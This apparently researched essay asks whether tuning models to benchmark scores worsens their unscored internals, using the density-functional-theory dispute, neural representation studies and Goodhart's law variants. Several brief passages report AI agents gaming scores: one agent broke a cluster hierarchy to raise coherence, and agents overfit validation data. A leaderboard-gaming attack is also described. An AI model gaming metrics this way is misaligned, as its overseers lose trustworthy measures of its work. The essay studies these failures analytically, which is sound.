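# Does Optimising Benchmark Scores Degrade a Model's Internal Representations?

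## What does it mean for a model's score to rise while its inside gets worse?

Most scientific and machine-learning models contain numbers that theory does not fix, so developers adjust them until the model does well on a chosen measure. They tend to take a better score as a sign that the whole model has improved, but the parts nobody measured may have got worse. In computational chemistry, Medvedev, Bushmarinov and Sun (2017), in *Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional*, examined 128 density functionals, which are formulas that give the energy of a system of electrons from its electron density (the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point). They claimed that many functionals developed since the early 2000s gave more accurate energies but less accurate densities. *Density Functional Theory is Not Straying from the Path* (2017) disputed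 this within weeks.

### The terms

A model computes an output from an input, such as an energy from a molecule or the word "dog" from a photograph. The adjustable numbers in the computation are its parameters. A heavily fitted density functional has about twenty, according to *Studies of electron density lead to discovery of disturbing trends* (2017), and a large language model has billions. Training changes the parameters to meet an objective. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that the parameters usually stay fixed once developers have released a model. In a neural network, the objective is a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones. The training program calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many times.

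The benchmark score is a separate number that people use to tune, select or rank a model, and they compute it on a fixed set of test cases. Fixed cases allow a fair comparison. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) explains that if two systems face the same test, any difference in the results comes from the systems. In machine learning, the test cases are supposed to be distinct from the training data, so the score mostly affects a model indirectly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes how developers may run benchmarks regularly while they build a system. They can then keep whatever raises the score. Chemists who fit functionals use the score more directly, tuning the parameters to the energies and shapes of, typically, a few hundred molecules. Both practices count as optimising a benchmark score.

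In both cases the score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of what they want. Chemists don't need a new functional to calculate the energies of a few hundred molecules when they already know those energies.

"Inside" needs a more exact definition. A neural network computes in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write the whole network as f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾ and define its representation at layer l as the matrix

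R = (f⁽ˡ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾)(X),

where X is a set of inputs. Feed in a thousand photographs, stop at the fifth layer, write down the value of every neuron, and the result is R, with one row for each photograph and one column for each neuron. An internal representation is this pattern of values, together with the way it encodes information about the input.

Philosophers ask for more than this engineering definition. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) revisits Jerry Fodor's puzzle about an internal state that occurs when a dog is in view, but also when a horse is in view in bad light. Correlation alone cannot settle whether the state stands for dogs, or for dogs and badly lit horses. The engineering definition leaves this question open, which matters only when someone wants to say that a representation has become more or less true.

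An unscored property is anything that the model's parameters determine but the benchmark does not measure. It may be an intermediate quantity or another output.

### Densities, clouds and hidden features

An electron density, a cloud process in a climate simulation and the hidden features of an image classifier are all unscored properties that can change when the parameters change. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, explain why they are still very different kinds of thing. In machine learning, a model is good if it predicts data held back from training, and hardly anyone minds what its internal numbers are. Natural scientists mostly care about the hidden quantities. Physicists think that forces, charges and wave functions exist, and they judge a theory partly by whether it gets them right.

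The density has a correct value, and theory connects it to the score because the exact functional gives its lowest energy at the exact density. A functional that produces a good energy from a bad density must therefore contain a mistake. A simulated cloud process also represents something real and can be inaccurate, but no comparable theorem connects it to whatever number the climate modellers tuned.

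Hidden features have no correct value. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, swaps two columns of R but leaves the network's output unchanged. Deep networks have an enormous number of such equivalent arrangements, and Hogg and Villar observe that practitioners do not regard this as a problem. So a strange feature, unlike a strange density, is not necessarily an error. A finding about functionals gives researchers a reason to look for something similar in networks, but it is not evidence that they will find it.

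### What "worse" can mean

For electron densities, "worse" means further from the exact density. Medvedev and colleagues used atoms and ions with very few electrons, for which the exact density is known, so they could measure each functional's error as a distance from it.

Researchers who study networks need another measure, and an obvious one is how useful the features learned on one task are for another, which is called transfer. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers with a range of loss functions. Many of these beat the standard loss on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used as the field's main test, but the resulting features did substantially worse on other tasks when they were kept fixed. When the researchers continued training the whole network on the new task, the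 choice of loss made little difference. Whether a network has become less useful therefore depends on whether its features will be used unchanged or trained further.

For neuroscientists, worse can mean less like a biological system. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared vision networks with recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a region involved in recognising objects. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the neurons' responses from the network's units, then measured how much of the variation it captured in recordings not used for the fit. A low figure means the network is a poor model of the brain, but it is not an engineering defect. Linsley and colleagues think that unbiological strategies may be highly valuable for tasks such as analysing biomedical images.

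The remaining sense of "worse" is "less orderly". In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe a fractured entangled representation, in which a network holds one concept in several redundant pieces while unrelated concepts interfere with each other. They imagine a network that has separate mechanisms for counting bricks and counting apples, and whose count is also disturbed by the kind of object. The ideal is a unified factored representation, in which the network uses one counting mechanism for everything and keeps it separate from what it knows about apples. Disorder of this kind may not show up in any output. The reason for calling it worse is Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis that a disordered network will be less able to generalise, invent and go on learning.

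A network could easily do badly on one of these measures and well on another. For example, it might come to resemble a monkey's visual system less but transfer better to new tasks, so whether its inside got worse depends on which measure is used.

### Three claims that people run together

Write θ for a model's parameters, S(θ) for its score, and Q(θ) for the quality of some unscored property by whichever yardstick applies.

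The modest claim is that a good score does not guarantee good internals. Two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, can have the same score S but very different internal quality Q. One clear pair is enough to prove this, and it is close to a truism because a single number can hardly determine everything a model computes.

A stronger claim is that raising the score, S, improves the quality of the model's internals, Q, only up to some point, after which S keeps rising while Q stays flat.

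The important claim is that improving the score makes the internals worse. This means that Q falls as S rises, and that what the developers did to raise S causes the fall. Causation is a large part of the claim and often the part with the least evidence.

These three cases call for different responses. If a good score merely fails to guarantee good internals, it makes sense to inspect the internals too. If Q has stopped improving, more work on the score neither helps nor harms it. There is a reason to stop early or change the target only if the optimisation does harm.

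A stall and a decline are easy to confuse in practice. Linsley and colleagues report that the match between networks and primate vision has levelled off and in some cases worsened. They compare EVA-02, a 2023 network that is more accurate than people on their version of ImageNet, with MobileNetV3 from 2019, and find that the two match monkey neurons about equally well. From that pair alone, one could conclude only that the match had not improved over four years of rising accuracy. The evidence for a decline comes from the other models in the set, among which the match rose with accuracy up to a network called TResNet and fell as accuracy increased further.

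### What each kind of study can show

The most direct design follows one model through tuning and measures S and Q at several points. The architecture stays the same throughout, so if Q drops while S rises, researchers can see the drop and when it happened. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports a small before-and-after case. Image models of the CLIP family, which learn from pictures with the help of language, organised their inputs in a way that resembled how language models do it, and the resemblance weakened after further training to classify ImageNet. Whether resembling a language model makes an image model better is a separate question. Studies of one model also usually lack a comparison run. A model that loses something during extra training on ImageNet might have lost it during extra training on anything, so attributing the loss to optimising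 the score would require tuning a second copy towards a different target.

Researchers can also compare many existing models by score or by date, as Medvedev and colleagues did with their 128 functionals and Linsley and colleagues did with hundreds of vision networks. This can reveal a turning point in a whole field, which no single model can. But models with different scores also differ in many other ways. The more accurate vision networks may also be larger, have a different architecture or have been trained on far more pictures, and any of these might change Q. To address this, Linsley and colleagues drew their models from one software library with standardised implementations, used only models whose final training was on ImageNet, and tested whether size, architecture or training data accounted for the match with neurons. Among the more accurate networks, none of these did. This rules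 out some other explanations, but it doesn't show that accuracy is the cause. Kornblith and colleagues come closer to an experiment, because they deliberately varied the loss function.

Ordering functionals by date is also a problem, because a yearly average depends on who published that year. *Density Functional Theory is Not Straying from the Path* attributes the decline in density accuracy to one group's recent functionals.

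In a matched-output comparison, researchers find or build two models with nearly identical outputs and compare their internal representations. Kumar and colleagues did this with two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull but represent it very differently inside. Klabunde and colleagues explain that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. The reverse does not follow, because the same outputs can come from different representations. A matched pair can therefore prove that a good score does not guarantee good representations. It cannot by itself show deterioration, because both models have the same score and neither is an earlier version of the other.

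Matched pairs whose outputs agree on easy inputs may still give different outputs on unfamiliar ones. Whether their internal representations count as different also depends on the measure, since two representations that differ only by a rotation are identical under some measures but not others.

### Two expectations

Many researchers expect a model that performs better to have better representations. According to Medvedev and colleagues, chemists made a similar assumption for years, that functionals which gave more accurate energies were closer to the exact functional. Huh and colleagues give the most developed version of this view in machine learning. They compared 78 vision models and found that those which did well on a broad set of tasks represented images in similar ways, while weak models varied more. They conjecture that capable networks are all approaching one shared statistical model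 of the world. They argue, in part, that each additional task constrains a model's representations, so a model that can do many tasks has fewer possible ways to represent its inputs.

Kumar and colleagues call this outlook representational optimism, and they doubt it. They argue that a network can satisfy every constraint anyone tests and still be fractured inside, because conventional training optimises directly for correct outputs and can reach them without finding the underlying regularities. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from a toy setting and that enough data might eventually unify a fractured network. But they point out that data is scarcest at the frontiers of knowledge, where new hypotheses and new kinds of art have few precedents, so the constraints Huh and colleagues rely on would be weakest there.

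## Why would fitting one number make other parts of a model worse?

People who worry about tuning to a benchmark usually cite Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart's own version, written about monetary policy in 1975, was more cautious. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. Neither wording explains what would go wrong inside a model. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants, each with a different mechanism. Some of these mechanisms make an unscored property worse, while others only leave it less good than the score suggests.

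### Errors that cancel

Suppose a model computes two quantities, A and B, whose true values are 10 and 5. Its developers score only the sum, A + B, which should be 15. The model's formula for A is wrong and gives 12 whatever the parameter settings. B starts at its correct value of 5, so the sum is 17 and the scored error is 2.

The developers can adjust B, so they tune it down to 3, the only value that brings the sum to 15. The scored error falls from 2 to 0, but the error in B rises from 0 to 2. The model now has compensating errors, two mistakes that cancel only in the scored output. If someone later uses the model to calculate A + 3B, which should be 25, the tuned model gives 21, while the untuned model would have given 27. Tuning has doubled the error from 2 to 4.

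The tuning made B worse, since B was right before it and wrong afterwards. Neither noise nor excessive tuning caused the error. Collecting more measurements of A + B would not help, because fitting any of them would push B towards 3.

The harm depends on where B starts. If B starts at 9, the sum is 21, and the developers lower B towards 3. As B falls from 9 to 5, the scored error falls from 6 to 2 and the error in B falls from 4 to 0, so the score and the internals improve together. As B falls further to 3, the scored error drops to 0, but the error in B rises back to 2. In general, if A has a fixed error of e, a perfect score requires an error of −e in B. B therefore ends up worse than it began only if its initial error was smaller in size than e. A model whose parts experts derived carefully from theory is thus more vulnerable to this harm than a network that starts from random numbers.

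Compensating errors come closest to the causal variant of Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes that variant as one where the link between proxy and goal is not causal, so intervening on one may not affect the other. Forcing the sum to be correct doesn't repair A, even though correct parts would produce a correct sum.

### Many settings with the same score

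Now suppose the developers can adjust A as well. They could reach the true values, 10 and 5, but 12 and 3 would score equally well, and so would 100 and −85, so the result depends on the tuning procedure. If they start from 12 and 5 and repeatedly make the small changes that lower the squared error fastest, A and B fall by equal amounts, because each affects the sum equally. The procedure stops at 11 and 4, where the score is perfect and A is closer to its true value, but B, which started out correct, is now wrong.

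In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in real training pipelines. They call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknown parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts can be used to estimate this rate, but not β and D separately.

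For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 gives growth of 0.1 a day, and so does β = 0.6 with D = 2. Someone fitting the first weeks of data could not tell these apart. But over the full epidemic, the model's standard formula gives a peak of about 15% of the population infected at once in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of settings whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and which setting the fitting produced depended on the starting value of D.

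They found the same thing in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets the random starting values and the order of the training pictures. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

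The team also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions' agreement with human judgements ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations for various jobs and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. These tests measure outputs on unusual inputs, so they reveal internal differences only indirectly.

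D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a true conflict between the score and the goal. In one example of such a conflict, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink helped to predict the label, so any model with the best possible score would have used it, and every copy should have had the same defect. In an underspecified pipeline, the copies have different defects, and some have few. Underspecification should therefore make the quality of the internals vary between copies, with no tendency to improve or worsen as the score rises. This supports only the claim that a good score does not guarantee good internals.

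### Picking the luckiest candidate

Developers often train many candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Part of that score is luck. Write S = Q + ε, where S is the score, Q is the quality that the developers care about and ε is random noise. Suppose that Q and ε are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of the variation in scores then comes from quality, so the expected quality of a candidate is half its score:

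E[Q | S] = S/2.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning candidate scores about 4.6, twice its expected quality of about 2.3. But the winner is still far better than the average candidate, and a longer search finds better ones. The best of 10 has an expected quality of only 1.1, and the best of 100 about 1.8.

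Selecting on a noisy proxy leads to regressional Goodhart, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is an imperfect guide, so the tallest candidate will probably not be the best player, but a coach who picks tall people still does better than one who picks at random. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the proxy is can correct for it, here by halving the score. We should therefore expect a model selected on a noisy score to be worse than its score suggests, but this alone is no reason to expect the selection to make the model worse.

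However, if the noise includes rare, large errors, a longer search can find a higher score but, on average, a worse model. Suppose the score equals Q for 999 candidates in 1,000, and a fault in the test adds 20 points to the score of the other one. A search of 100 candidates probably includes no faulty score, and the winner's expected quality is about 2.3. A search of 1,000 probably does include one, which wins whatever the candidate's quality, so the winner's expected quality drops to about 1.4.

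In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. They prove that which one holds depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal, meaning how often extreme discrepancies occur. Developers rarely know how often they occur for their own benchmarks.

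### Attributes that compete for a budget

Compensating errors arise when one part of a model offsets another part's mistake. An unscored property can also get worse without any mistake in the model, because improving the score uses up something the property depends on.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all grow indefinitely. An optimiser receives a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes and raises the proxy step by step towards the highest value it can reach.

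Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents limited attention and screen space. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because well-being is very hard to measure. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being and already uses its whole budget of 100.

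| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. Utility rises at first, because a small loss of diversity brings in a lot of revenue while revenue is scarce. It then falls below its starting value, as the optimiser gives up more and more diversity and well-being for very small gains.

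The omitted attributes end up so low because lowering them frees budget for the scored ones. If the optimiser's final state left an omitted attribute above its minimum, lowering it slightly and using the freed budget on a scored attribute would raise the proxy, so that state would not be the best one for the proxy.

The main theorem gives a condition under which optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings utility down to any chosen level or lower, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Under some technical assumptions, diminishing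 returns are enough to meet it, meaning that each further unit of budget spent on an attribute adds less utility and the gain eventually shrinks towards zero. The choice of optimisation algorithm makes no difference.

This mechanism implies deterioration only after a period of improvement, and only if the scored and omitted attributes compete. The theorem concerns states of the world that people value, and applying it to the inside of a network requires a further argument. A small network has a limited number of neurons, and an image classifier can free some of them by discarding differences between pictures that share a label. But if one feature serves both the scored task and the unscored one, the two do not compete, and improving the feature for one can help the other.

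Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify two cases in which raising the proxy is safe. If the optimiser has to hold constant every attribute the proxy omits, any gain in a suitably designed proxy is an equal gain in utility. Small changes are also safe if the proxy contains the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of budget, and if the optimiser never reduces an omitted attribute without using the budget this frees. The table shows this second case from the start to the midway point, after which the designers would have to change the proxy or stop optimising.

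In Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant, a proxy and a goal move together over the usual range but not beyond it. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes one subtype in which omitted factors dominate the system's behaviour after optimisation, and another in which optimisation pushes the system across a threshold into a different regime.

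*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports a recent engineering case that looks very similar. An AI agent was meant to improve a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of clusters. It raised the coherence score by using more and smaller clusters, until those at the deeper levels held single items and the hierarchy became unusable. The engineers then limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. Even so, in 15 runs with more than 150 iterations, the agent never met the targets for coherence, genre purity and cluster size at the same time. The engineers concluded that the trade-off was structural and that further tuning would not remove it.

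### Using the same test for years

A fixed test set contains only a sample of the cases that matter, so every score includes some luck. For a model whose developers have never consulted the test set, *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) gives the chance error as roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of test cases. With 10,000 cases, that is about one percentage point.

Researchers who look at the test results before designing their next model may keep whatever suits those particular test cases. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that a model chosen this way is no longer independent of the test data, so the usual statistical guarantees fail and the test error may be much too low. By the late 2010s, researchers had been comparing models on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of pictures in ten classes, for almost a decade. Much of the progress they reported might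 have been limited to those pictures.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested this by building new test sets from the original image sources, following the original labelling procedures as closely as possible. Every model scored lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, and these drops seem at first to confirm the worry.

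But later models lost less accuracy on the new test pictures than earlier ones did. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old pictures, the later models should have lost the most, since they came after more years of tuning. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model in the study fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each extra point of accuracy on the old pictures went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet pictures and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 pictures, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the new pictures had been matched to the old ones. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 of the original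 11.7 points remained unexplained.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner comparison. It randomly splits each competition's test set into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their public scores throughout the competition, but the private scores decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, they rose together almost one for one. Public scores typically exceeded private ones by less than one percentage point. The gaps were larger among the top entries in a few competitions with unusual data, such as one with only 90 public test cases and one whose data came from seven people.

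Both studies are now old, but later evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to compare two ways of choosing settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. One used the test set itself, which textbooks forbid, and the other used a separate validation set. On CIFAR-10, choosing on the test set gained nothing in 48% of runs, nearly always because the same settings scored best on both sets. In a task of recognising paraphrases, it gained nothing in only 13% of runs. On 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in the main results, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and model rankings barely changed. However, each run tried only 30 settings, far fewer than a whole research field tries in a decade.

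*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds no sign of harmful over-selection in about 60% of searches for good settings, but at least some in the other 40% or so.

The effect may be small because successful strategies are simple. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents search for good models on eight datasets. They then compressed each agent's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, or short pieces of text, and gave it to a fresh agent that had no access to the validation data. The fresh agents largely matched the original performance. A prompt that short cannot hold much information about the quirks of thousands of test cases. When the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score above all else, many overfit, and the gains disappeared when fresh agents tried to reproduce them from short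 prompts.

The main dissent concerns benchmarks that report many scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) describes an attack on four collections of language-model tests. The attackers submitted thousands of random programs that sent each question to one of two models, then used the feedback to combine these programs into a final entry. They counted the entry as a false winner if it ranked first on the reused cases but not on fresh ones. The attack produced a false winner in 95% of trials on average when the leaderboard revealed any entry that no earlier one had beaten on every task, and in 49% when it revealed only new records in the overall score. This is adversarial Goodhart, in which someone deliberately games the proxy. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same weakness, but developers with a financial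 stake in a ranking have a motive to look for it.

Repeated testing thus inflates scores, usually slightly, but an inflated score only overstates how accurate a model is. The model itself would get worse only if researchers gave up real accuracy for lucky gains on the old cases, and the ImageNet results show no sign of that. These studies measured only whether a score held up on new cases of the same kind, and a network with disorderly or fragile features could easily pass that test. They also don't settle what happens when a language model's training text includes the test questions, which can raise its score even if nobody tunes to the test.

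### When tuning should help

The same mechanisms suggest when fitting a score should improve the unscored parts of a model. In the first example, the developers made B worse because they could not change the formula for A. A more flexible model lets them change it, but flexibility alone only got them to A = 11 and B = 4. If they also score A + 3B, they have two equations for two unknowns, and the only perfect solution is A = 10 and B = 5.

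This works only if the targets differ in kind, since a thousand more measurements of A + B would add nothing. Varied targets help even when A cannot change. The least-squares compromise between the two sums is then B = 4.2, which is off by 0.8, whereas tuning to A + B alone left B off by 2. Neither sum comes out exactly right, so the developers can tell that something in the formula is wrong, which they could not have seen by scoring only A + B.

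They could also build in something they already know. If independent measurements show that B is 5, they can fix it there, and tuning A to match the sum will bring it to 10. Epidemiologists do something similar when they estimate D from data on how long patients stay infectious, and β from surveys of social contact. The constraint has to be correct, because fixing B at 3 would move A to 12, and the two errors would again cancel in the sum.

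No practical set of tests supplies enough equations to determine every parameter in a network with billions of them, so much of the result depends on the constraints and on which solutions training tends to reach. Adding varied targets can also require many more test cases. Allouah and Duchi prove that if a benchmark must rank models reliably under every weighting of its criteria, the number of test cases needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit set by how many models people submit.

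## Did energy-fitted density functionals get worse electron densities?

Chemists use density functional theory to calculate the energies of molecules and solids. In principle, Schrödinger's equation gives these energies, but its solution depends on the positions of all the electrons at once, which means 30 coordinates for the ten electrons of a water molecule. The electron density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are. In 1964, Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density of a system in its lowest-energy state determines its energy. An exact functional, E[n], that turns a density n into an energy must therefore exist, but the proof does not give a formula for it. For any arrangement of nuclei, E[n] is lowest at the exact density, where it equals the exact energy.

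Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham then found a way to confine the problem to one term. They wrote the energy as

E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + U[n] + X[n].

T is the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that do not interact but have the same density as the real ones. V is the energy of the electrons' attraction to the nuclei, and U is the energy of the charge cloud's repulsion with itself. Programs can calculate all three. X, the exchange-correlation energy, covers every remaining quantum effect, and nobody has a usable exact formula for it. In *Seven Useful Questions in Density Functional Theory*, Crisostomo, Pederson and colleagues (2023) count more than 400 approximations to X, and chemists pick one of these when they choose a functional.

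A program starts with a guessed density, uses the slope of the functional to work out the forces on the imaginary electrons, and calculates the new density those forces would produce. It repeats the last two steps with each new density until the density stops changing. The result, called the self-consistent density, is the one for which the approximate functional gives the lowest energy.

*Improving results by improving densities* (Sim, Song and colleagues, 2022) points out that the approximation therefore enters the calculation twice, since its slope determines the density and its value determines the energy. The paper illustrates the difference with a smooth curve that stays close in height to a sharply kinked curve but has a very different slope near the kink. So a functional can, at least in principle, give good energies and poor densities.

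Developers fill in the missing term in two main ways. The first is to build a formula that obeys known facts about the exact functional, for example that the term is never positive and that it has a known value for a uniform gas of electrons. PBE is a standard functional of this kind. PBE0 replaces a quarter of PBE's exchange energy with the value from Hartree–Fock theory, an older method in which each electron moves in the average field of the others. The quarter comes from a theoretical argument. Functionals that mix in Hartree–Fock exchange are called hybrids.

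The alternative is to write a flexible formula and fit its parameters to known molecular energies. Donald Truhlar's group developed many heavily fitted functionals, including M06, M11 and MN15. Machine-learned functionals such as DM21 and Skala take fitting much further. Many functionals lie in between, such as B3LYP, a very popular hybrid with only a few fitted parameters.

### The 2017 finding

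Michael Medvedev and colleagues tested how well functionals reproduce the electron densities of the smallest difficult systems they could find. They chose 14: the neutral atoms beryllium and neon, and 12 positive ions such as B³⁺, which has two electrons, and Ne⁶⁺, which has four. All have closed shells, meaning their electrons are paired.

They had also tried negative ions. According to *Studies of electron density lead to discovery of disturbing trends*, the theorist John Perdew told them this was a fundamental flaw, and they dropped those ions when he joined the project. The likely reason is that common functionals bind the extra electron too weakly. In *Quantifying Density Errors in DFT*, Sim, Song and Burke (2018) report that with many functionals about 0.35 of an electron escapes from the negative hydrogen ion, H⁻.

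For each of the 14 systems, the team calculated a reference density with coupled-cluster theory, a computationally demanding method that is very nearly exact for so few electrons. According to the abstract of a later talk by Medvedev, they compared each functional's density, its gradient (how steeply it changes from place to place) and its Laplacian (roughly, how sharply it curves) with the reference. They put the three errors on a common scale and ranked each functional by its largest error.

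Until the early 2000s, electron densities became more accurate as the theory improved. Functionals that used only the density at each point were the least accurate, those that also used its gradient were better, and hybrids were better still. Then the trend reversed, and a large fraction of the modern functionals gave worse densities than functionals from 1974. The best functionals were all derived from theory, by different groups using several approaches. The worst either predated 1985 or came from fitting a flexible formula.

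Medvedev and colleagues blamed developers who had given up physical constraints for flexibility. Fitting selects formulas that give the right energies for the chosen molecules, and a flexible formula can do that without having the right slope. An accurate energy from an inaccurate density would then be the result of errors that cancel. *A conundrum for density functional theory* (2017), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, discussed this possibility.

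This is an interpretation of a historical trend, since the team did not fit any functionals themselves to see how the densities changed. Perdew and his coauthor Jianwei Sun also develop functionals from theoretical constraints, so they had a stake in the comparison.

### Nine functionals and some unusual ions

Kepp's *Comment on "Density functional theory is straying from the path"* (2017), published in *Science*, repeated the objections he had raised in *Density Functional Theory is Not Straying from the Path*. He traced the reversal to nine functionals, all from one research group and almost all from 2011 and 2012. Medvedev and colleagues had included only three functionals from 2013, none from 2014 and two from 2015, and the two from 2015 returned to the earlier trend. Kepp also listed several recent functionals by other groups that they had left out.

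In *interesting article in Science on DFT*, a post to a computational chemistry mailing list, Lehtola (2017) remarked that a less catchy version of the result would be that the Minnesota functionals, developed by Truhlar's group, fail to reproduce the densities of small systems. Kepp accepted that these functionals had apparently lost some accuracy on the small ions in exchange for better molecular energies, and he thought the pattern might be a sign of overfitting. However, he rejected the generalisation to the whole field.

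Kepp also objected to the choice of ions. Ten of the 14 systems have charges between +3 and +8, whereas atoms in ordinary molecules rarely have a net charge above 2. Removing so many electrons takes tens of electronvolts, far more than an ordinary chemical reaction supplies, and leaves a very compact density. The choice also favours hybrids, because Hartree–Fock theory describes two-electron ions extremely well. When he left out the six two-electron ions, Hartree–Fock theory's average density error roughly doubled, and many functionals were more accurate.

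Kepp's most important objection was that the energies and densities came from different systems. Medvedev and colleagues had tested densities on atoms and ions, but the claim that modern functionals give better energies rested on published tests of ordinary molecules. Showing that a functional gets good energies from bad densities requires measuring both on the same systems.

Kepp did this using known ionisation energies. Removing two electrons from B⁺ leaves B³⁺, and the measured energy needed is about 63.1 electronvolts (eV). He calculated this energy with a range of functionals, then did the same for carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, fluorine and neon. These calculations covered 12 of the 14 systems. For boron, B3LYP was off by only 0.03 eV, while PBE0, whose form comes from theory, had one of the largest errors, at about 0.27 eV.

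He then plotted the energy errors against the density errors of the larger four-electron ions. For each functional, the points lay close to a straight line, and both errors grew as the charge rose. M06-2X, a heavily fitted Minnesota functional, did well in this comparison. It had ranked very low in the original study, mainly because of its Laplacian.

These straight lines are weaker evidence than they look because, as Kepp notes, they reflect the increasing charge, which makes the calculation harder for every functional. Similarly, a student's marks in physics and chemistry might both fall as the exams get harder, but this does not tell us whether students who are better at physics are also better at chemistry. The original dispute is about how functionals compare with each other.

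Still, the two Minnesota functionals, MN15 and M06, gave poor energies for the ions themselves. Sim, Song and Burke later calculated some of the same double ionisations. For the step from Ne⁶⁺ to Ne⁸⁺, the error was −14 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) for B3LYP, −21 for PBE, −37 for MN15 and −66 for M06. Chemists generally hope for errors of about 1 kcal/mol, and one eV is about 23 kcal/mol. MN15 and M06 also had the largest errors for boron, nitrogen and oxygen. Kepp had likewise found M06 almost as bad as Hartree–Fock theory for neon.

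M06 and MN15 get both the energies and the densities of these ions wrong. Their fitted formulas work well on molecules like those used in fitting but badly on compact ions. Fitting may still be at fault, but the problem would be poor extrapolation. M06-2X is an exception to this pattern.

### The authors' reply and two further tests

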